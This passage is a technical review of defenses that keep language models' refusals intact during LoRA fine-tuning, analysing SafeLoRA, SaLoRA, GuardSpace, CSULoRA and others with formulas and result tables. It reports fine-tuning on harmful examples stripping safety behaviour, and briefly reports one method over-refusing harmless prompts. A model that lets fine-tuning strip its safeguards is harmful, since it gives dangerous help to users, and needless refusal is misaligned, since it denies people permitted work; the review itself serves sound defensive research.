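If fine-tuning weakens refusals because its updates point in harmful directions, restricting those directions should keep refusals intact. Several groups have built adapters that do this as a defense, and their results also help show whether direction matters. The best evidence that it does comes from methods that stop an update from changing how the model processes harmful prompts. Methods that confine updates to an estimated alignment direction have less consistent results, and some of their benefit may come from making the update smaller.

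### Two opposite designs

SafeLoRA compares an aligned model with an unaligned one and keeps the part of an update that lies along the difference between them. SaLoRA and GuardSpace instead find directions the model uses when handling harmful prompts and keep the update away from them.

These designs are hard to reconcile. If safety depends on the directions that alignment changed, SafeLoRA confines new changes to the same directions that the other methods try to protect. However, SafeLoRA estimates these directions from weights, while the other two methods use activations.

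### SafeLoRA's formula

For each weight matrix, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compute V = W_aligned − W_unaligned, usually from the public chat and base versions of a model. They then define a projection onto the output directions of V:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

After training, SafeLoRA replaces the update ΔW with ĈΔW in selected layers.

If V is square and has an inverse, this formula does nothing. In that case (VᵀV)⁻¹ = V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, so

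Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

Hsu and colleagues put adapters on the query and value matrices, which are square in Llama-2-7B. Alignment training usually changes a matrix at least slightly in every direction, so V is probably invertible. The columns of an invertible matrix span the whole output space, so projecting onto them leaves every update unchanged.

Their results with the exact formula are therefore puzzling. After training on 100 harmful examples, harmfulness averaged 4.66 on a 1-to-5 scale with ordinary LoRA and 1.18 with the exact projection. Multiplying by the identity could not have caused that drop. Rounding error may explain it, since inverting VᵀV is numerically unstable when V has very small singular values.

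In practice, SafeLoRA uses a shortcut that is about 250 times faster to compute:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. This is not a projection. It multiplies the part of the update along V's i-th output direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is the matching singular value of V.

Suppose V is a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.2 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its Frobenius norm is √0.05 ≈ 0.224. The exact formula leaves any update unchanged, but the shortcut multiplies its first row by 0.04/0.224 ≈ 0.18 and its second by 0.01/0.224 ≈ 0.04. The shortcut favors the direction that alignment changed more, but mostly makes the update much smaller.

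The shrinking should be more extreme in a real model. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, the average multiplier is ‖V‖/4096. A 4096 × 4096 matrix with entries typically 0.02 in size has a Frobenius norm of about 82. V is only the difference between two such matrices, so the average multiplier would be well below 0.02, and SafeLoRA would nearly switch off the adapter in the matrices it changes.

### The similarity threshold

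SafeLoRA computes the cosine between ΔW and CΔW for each matrix and replaces the update only where the cosine falls below a threshold τ. The cosine ignores the update's size, so the test depends on its direction. If C were an exact projection equal to the identity, the cosine would always be 1 and SafeLoRA would never replace an update.

When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, a threshold of τ = 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 adapted matrices for filtering. SafeLoRA reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 45.5% with ordinary LoRA to 8.8%, and lowered the summary score only from 50.7% to 49.8%. After fine-tuning on the summaries alone, filtering the same number of matrices reduced the ASR from 9.7% to 3.9% without reducing the summary score.

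This is evidence that a few matrices can account for much of the damage. It is weaker evidence that V captures a safety direction, because deleting the update in those seven matrices might have worked just as well.

For the purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues filtered every adapted matrix. The table includes MT-Bench, the test of open-ended answers.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness | ASR | MT-Bench |
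|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.058 | 3.0% | 6.31 |
| LoRA on harmful examples | 4.66 | 95.8% | 4.54 |
| The same adapter with SafeLoRA | 1.055 | 3.0% | 6.34 |

The filtered model is almost indistinguishable from the original, as we would expect if the filter had removed nearly the whole update. Hsu and colleagues justify filtering everything here because the distance between CΔW and ΔW is large, which they take as a sign of training in an unsafe direction. But that distance also grows with the size of ΔW, so a large distance could come from either an unsafe direction or a large update.

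### SaLoRA's filter on outputs

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, build their filter from about 300 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. They run these through the original model, record each layer's outputs, and find the 32 directions in which the outputs are strongest. If the columns of U are these directions, the filter is

C = I − UUᵀ

The adapter's output passes through this fixed filter throughout training, so the adapter cannot change a layer's output along the 32 protected directions for any prompt. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, it can still change the response to a harmful prompt along the other 4,064 directions.

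Removing 32 of 4,096 directions takes away less than 1% of a random update's squared norm, so the filter need not make updates much smaller, although training may rely heavily on the blocked directions. With ordinary initialization, SaLoRA learned to answer commonsense questions less well than LoRA. Li and colleagues fixed this by initializing the adapter from parts of W that matter for the new task.

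Four chat models were trained for one pass over Alpaca at a learning rate of 0.0002. For three of these models, at ranks 16 and 32, the table shows the percentage of answers to held-out harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 marked as unsafe.

| Model | Original | LoRA | SafeLoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 / 31.7 | 15.7 / 14.5 | 3.5 / 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 / 8.7 | 8.5 / 6.7 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
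| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 82.5 / 71.7 | 63.0 / 66.7 | 31.7 / 36.5 |

SaLoRA was much safer than LoRA at both ranks. With ordinary LoRA, the higher rank was less safe in one of these models and safer in the other two. Safety also showed no steady trend with rank after training on 15,000 commonsense questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of unsafe responses was 7.8% at rank 16, 5.8% at rank 32 and 8.5% at rank 64.

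Mistral was safer after fine-tuning than before. A filter that only blocks harmful changes can't explain this, so training must have strengthened safe answers in some other way. The test prompts came from AdvBench, as did the prompts used to build the filter, so SaLoRA probably did somewhat better on them than it would on unfamiliar requests.

Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original model's activations to recognize harmful prompts with safe answers. The classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer after LoRA training but hardly changed after SaLoRA training. This is compatible with the earlier finding that fine-tuned models still separate harmful from harmless prompts, because the separation may remain but shift so that the original classifiers no longer detect it.

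### GuardSpace's filter on inputs

GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, filters what an adapter reads instead of what it writes. It works as follows:

1. Run several hundred harmful prompts through the original model and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X.
2. Decompose XXᵀ and find the directions with an eigenvalue of zero, which the harmful prompts never use.
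3. Build the projection P onto those unused directions.
4. Train an adapter whose update is BAP instead of BA.

For every collected input x, Px = 0, so BAPx = 0 and the layer's output stays the same however A and B change. If this holds in every adapted layer, the next layer's inputs also stay the same. GuardSpace therefore avoids the problem that may have made weight freezing fail, where a frozen matrix received altered inputs from other parts of the model.

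The guarantee can be exact only for the collected prompts, and it is probably approximate even for those. A few hundred prompts contain thousands of tokens, which would normally have at least a small component along every input direction, so GuardSpace presumably has to treat small eigenvalues as zero to leave the adapter any room to learn.

GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of W that have the least effect on harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the projection P by removing it and keeping these starting values. A tenth of the training data was harmful, and the rest was either GSM8K or AGNEWS, a set of news articles to be sorted by topic. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

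| Model and task | Harmful score without P | Harmful score with P | Accuracy without P | Accuracy with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 52.0 | 3.6 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, AGNEWS | 58.8 | 2.4 | 91.7 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 61.6 | 12.4 | 50.8 | 49.0 |
| Mistral-7B, AGNEWS | 57.6 | 11.6 | 90.2 | 88.3 |

The GSM8K results are some of the best evidence that the direction of an update matters. The models learned almost the same amount of mathematics with and without the projection, so failure to train does not explain why the projected models were safer. The projection may still have made the updates smaller, but they were large enough to teach the task.

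Llama's harmful score on GSM8K also fell from 24.8 to 4.4 when P was built from 220 prompts instead of 120. More prompts cover more input directions, so the larger set may have represented harmful prompts better or just restricted the adapter more. Building P from ordinary prompts would help separate these explanations.

Some theories hold that the sensitive directions shift during training, and they predict that a fixed projection will eventually fail. GuardSpace showed no sign of such failure over eight passes, while ASR without the projection rose above 20% after six or seven.

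Ordinary LoRA did much less damage when the GSM8K data contained no harmful examples. Llama's harmful score rose from 4.4 before fine-tuning to 8.8 with ordinary LoRA, and fell from 4.4 to 2.8 with GuardSpace.

### CSULoRA's softer correction

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also uses SafeLoRA's difference V but weakens parts of the update gradually. It takes the strongest input and output directions of V, enough to hold 95% of V's squared norm, and uses them to split a trained update into four blocks. One block lies in these directions on both the input and output sides, two lie in them on one side each, and the fourth lies outside them on both.

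CSULoRA keeps the fully aligned block and multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref)

where E is the block's squared norm and E_ref is the squared norm of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the total. A block that is large compared with the aligned one therefore shrinks more.

Suppose the aligned block holds 10% of the update's squared norm, the two partly aligned blocks hold 20% each, and the last block holds 50%. Then E_ref is 0.15, and the multipliers are 0.43 for the partly aligned blocks and 0.23 for the last. CSULoRA therefore turns this update toward V and also shrinks its norm to about 45% of the original.

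Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. The table gives the ASR and the average score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B ASR | Llama-3.2-3B IFEval | Gemma-3-4B ASR | Gemma-3-4B IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7% | 73.6 | 2.5% | 76.5 |
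| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0 | 48.9% | 84.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9 | 4.0% | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6 | 54.6% | 85.0 |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 71.5% | 81.8 | 49.2% | 84.4 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2 | 1.4% | 85.8 |

CSULoRA restored safety in both models while keeping about 60% of Llama's gain in following instructions and all of Gemma's. But the experiment used one random seed, counted refusals by searching for phrases, and did not compare CSULoRA with multiplying the whole LoRA update by a single number. That comparison matters because Kim, Kwak and colleagues had lowered the ASR simply by halving an update.

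Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that V may mix safety with other things the model learned. This fits the evidence from Ponkshe and colleagues that the strongest alignment directions also matter for mathematics.

AlignGuard-LoRA takes the curvature approach, using Fisher information to separate the alignment-sensitive part of an update from the rest. It also adds penalties during training to limit changes that could damage alignment. It gave no protection in this test. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the recommended settings without tuning them, so the penalties may have been too weak for data that directly rewarded unsafe answers.

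### Penalizing changes to activations

*RefusalGuard* works with activations directly. It leaves all the original weights alone and trains small low-rank edits to the model's hidden states, a method called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). It first finds a set of refusal directions in the original model. If P_ref is the projection onto them, and an edit changes a hidden state from h to h̃, the penalty is

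‖P_ref(h̃ − h)‖²

Edits perpendicular to the refusal directions cost nothing.

After training on ten harmful examples, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B had attack success rates of 68–75% with LoRA and at most 3% with RefusalGuard. This comparison changes two things at once, since RefusalGuard adds a penalty and also edits hidden states instead of weights. Editing hidden states alone doesn't seem to preserve refusals, because models trained with ordinary ReFT also lost them quickly.

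GSM8K accuracy was lower with RefusalGuard than with LoRA, at 67% versus 76% for Llama and 60% versus 71% for Gemma. RefusalGuard's safety results also seem inconsistent. On AdvBench, Llama's ASR was 0.9%, but the paper's table seems to give the top harmfulness rating to 21% of the answers. The higher figure would still be far below LoRA's 67%, but it would mean that Llama still gave many harmful answers with RefusalGuard.

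### Freezing directions in new coordinates

In Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, the starting point is that individual weights may be the wrong thing to freeze. Their method, WSR-Tune, collects each layer's inputs on harmful prompts with safe answers and finds the main directions of those inputs. If these are the columns of U, the method rewrites the weights as

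W̃ = WU

Each entry of W̃ describes how strongly one output responds to one of these directions. WSR-Tune then measures how sensitive the loss on safety examples is to each entry, freezes the most sensitive 10%, and trains the rest. The main experiments use full fine-tuning, but there is also a LoRA version.

For comparison, the paper also uses the same rule to freeze ordinary weights instead. The models are copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K, and the attack success rate (ASR) is an average over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

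| Method | ASR | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Freezing ordinary weights | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Freezing in the new coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing sensitive parameters. The new coordinates added 2.3 points, and even this may overstate their effect. When Kim and colleagues also rotated the output coordinates at random, which adds no information about safety, the ASR was 8.2%, closer to the result for ordinary weights. The new coordinates helped much more in another test, which started from Llama-2-7B with separate safety training. Freezing 10% of the parameters there reduced the ASR from 53.8% to 34.0% in the ordinary coordinates and to 14.7% in the new ones.

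Freezing only 1% of the entries in the new coordinates worked about as well as freezing 10%, with an ASR of 6.8%. Freezing so few entries doesn't necessarily make the whole update much smaller, so the result is hard to explain by update size alone, though the frozen entries could be ones that training would otherwise have changed a lot.

The new coordinates only partly separate safety from other abilities. On prompts not used to build the coordinates, the frozen directions accounted for 53% of the squared activations for safety examples and 36% for GSM8K, compared with 32% and 29% with ordinary weights. WSR-Tune therefore protects directions that matter somewhat more for safety but are also used in mathematics.

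Protecting the wrong parts of a model may leave it less safe than fine-tuning with no protection. Kim and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, which freezes neurons identified as important to safety. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate (ASR) was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Treating safety as an earlier task

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on new tasks without losing old ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated refusal as the old task. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on harmless data with rank-8 LoRA and several standard defenses. The table gives results for GSM8K.

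| Method | What it tries to preserve | ASR | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| EWC | Weights with high Fisher values | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| LwF | The final layer's activations on the new data | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | Loss on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| DER | The model's original outputs on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% |

EWC is the closest of these methods to the curvature theory. It penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its Fisher value on the safety data, yet it protected refusals least on GSM8K. EWC treats each weight separately and so misses sensitive directions that combine many weights, which means this result doesn't refute the theory. On programming data, EWC reduced the ASR from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the score on the new task also fell from 20.7% to 8.5%, so much of the safety gain probably came from learning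 less of the task.

A-GEM and DER did much better, but they used 250 stored safety examples for GSM8K. They keep correcting the model's behavior during training, so they don't need a lasting safety direction. The A-GEM result agrees with an earlier result from Kim, Kwak and colleagues.

LwF's result is more surprising because the method uses no safety examples during fine-tuning. It preserved most refusals just by keeping the model's activations on the mathematics questions close to their original values. Limiting changes in activations generally can therefore help preserve refusals without an estimate of the safety directions, although LwF had the lowest mathematics score in the table.

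LwF's ASR was 2.7% when 10% of the examples were harmful but rose to 55.6% when 20% were, while DER's stayed at 3.5%. However, DER over-refused more often. With 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, compared with 3.0% for LwF.

### How SafeLoRA and SaLoRA did in other tests

Several of these papers tested SafeLoRA as a baseline, with widely varying results. Each row of the table uses the safety measure chosen by the group that ran the test, so only the two percentages within a row are comparable.

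| Tested by | Model | Training data | LoRA | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K, 10% harmful | 56.0% | 36.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Movie reviews, 10% harmful | 48.0% | 11.2% |
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K, 10% harmful | 76.7% | 24.4% |
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Movie reviews, 10% harmful | 78.3% | 72.4% |
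| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Instructions, 5% harmful | 60.6% | 62.1% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Instructions, 5% harmful | 48.9% | 4.0% |

The threshold may explain much of this variation. In the first row, SafeLoRA and LoRA also had identical GSM8K accuracy, which suggests that no matrix fell below the threshold. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that τ = 0.35 selected very few matrices and made a negligible difference, so they used 0.5. SafeLoRA nearly deletes the update to each matrix it selects and leaves the other updates unchanged, so a small change in the cosines could greatly change the result.

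SaLoRA also did worse outside its original paper. In tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, it lowered the ASR from 60.6% to 40.6% in Llama but raised it from 48.9% to 54.6% in Gemma. The training data in these tests included some harmful answers, whereas SaLoRA's original tests used harmless data. Keeping 32 output directions fixed may prevent accidental damage but still let a model learn harmful answers through the remaining directions.

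### Whether a smaller update would do as well

A defense can look safe because it stops the model from learning. Kim, Won and colleagues tested AsFT, which penalizes updates that stray from an alignment direction, and SafeDelta, which removes parts of an update after training. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, their attack success rates were 5.3% and 5.6%, both lower than WSR-Tune's. But both scored just under 20% on GSM8K, compared with 41.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues measured 20% for the same model before any fine-tuning, so the two defenses may have prevented nearly all the learning.

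A fair test would scale the ordinary LoRA update down to the same norm as the constrained one, or retrain the ordinary adapter at a lower learning rate so that both models learn the task equally well. None of the main comparisons for SafeLoRA, SaLoRA, GuardSpace or CSULoRA does either. This is a serious gap because, in Xie and Alanwar's test, weakening the whole adapter evenly worked as well as their separate cap for each matrix. That test measured general forgetting, so the result could differ for refusals.

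Hsu and colleagues provide some incidental evidence about the learning rate. They left Llama-3-8B out of their Alpaca results because fine-tuning it at a suitable learning rate raised its ASR by only about 3 points. SafeLoRA therefore had little damage to repair at that rate. A higher rate harmed safety more but also made the model much less useful.

The evidence that an update's direction matters is stronger for GuardSpace and WSR-Tune. GuardSpace's projection cut the harmful score from 52.0 to 3.6 with almost no loss in mathematics, and most of WSR-Tune's benefit came from freezing 1% of the entries. The choice of directions also mattered in the LoX experiments, which strengthened selected directions before fine-tuning. However, GuardSpace's ablation used partly harmful data, and WSR-Tune's used full fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker for LoRA on entirely harmless data. In an Alpaca test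 by Hsu and colleagues, SafeLoRA reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 86.7% to 6.7%, but shrinking the update could explain the reduction. SaLoRA also made models much safer after training on Alpaca, but its comparison with LoRA used a single learning rate for both methods.
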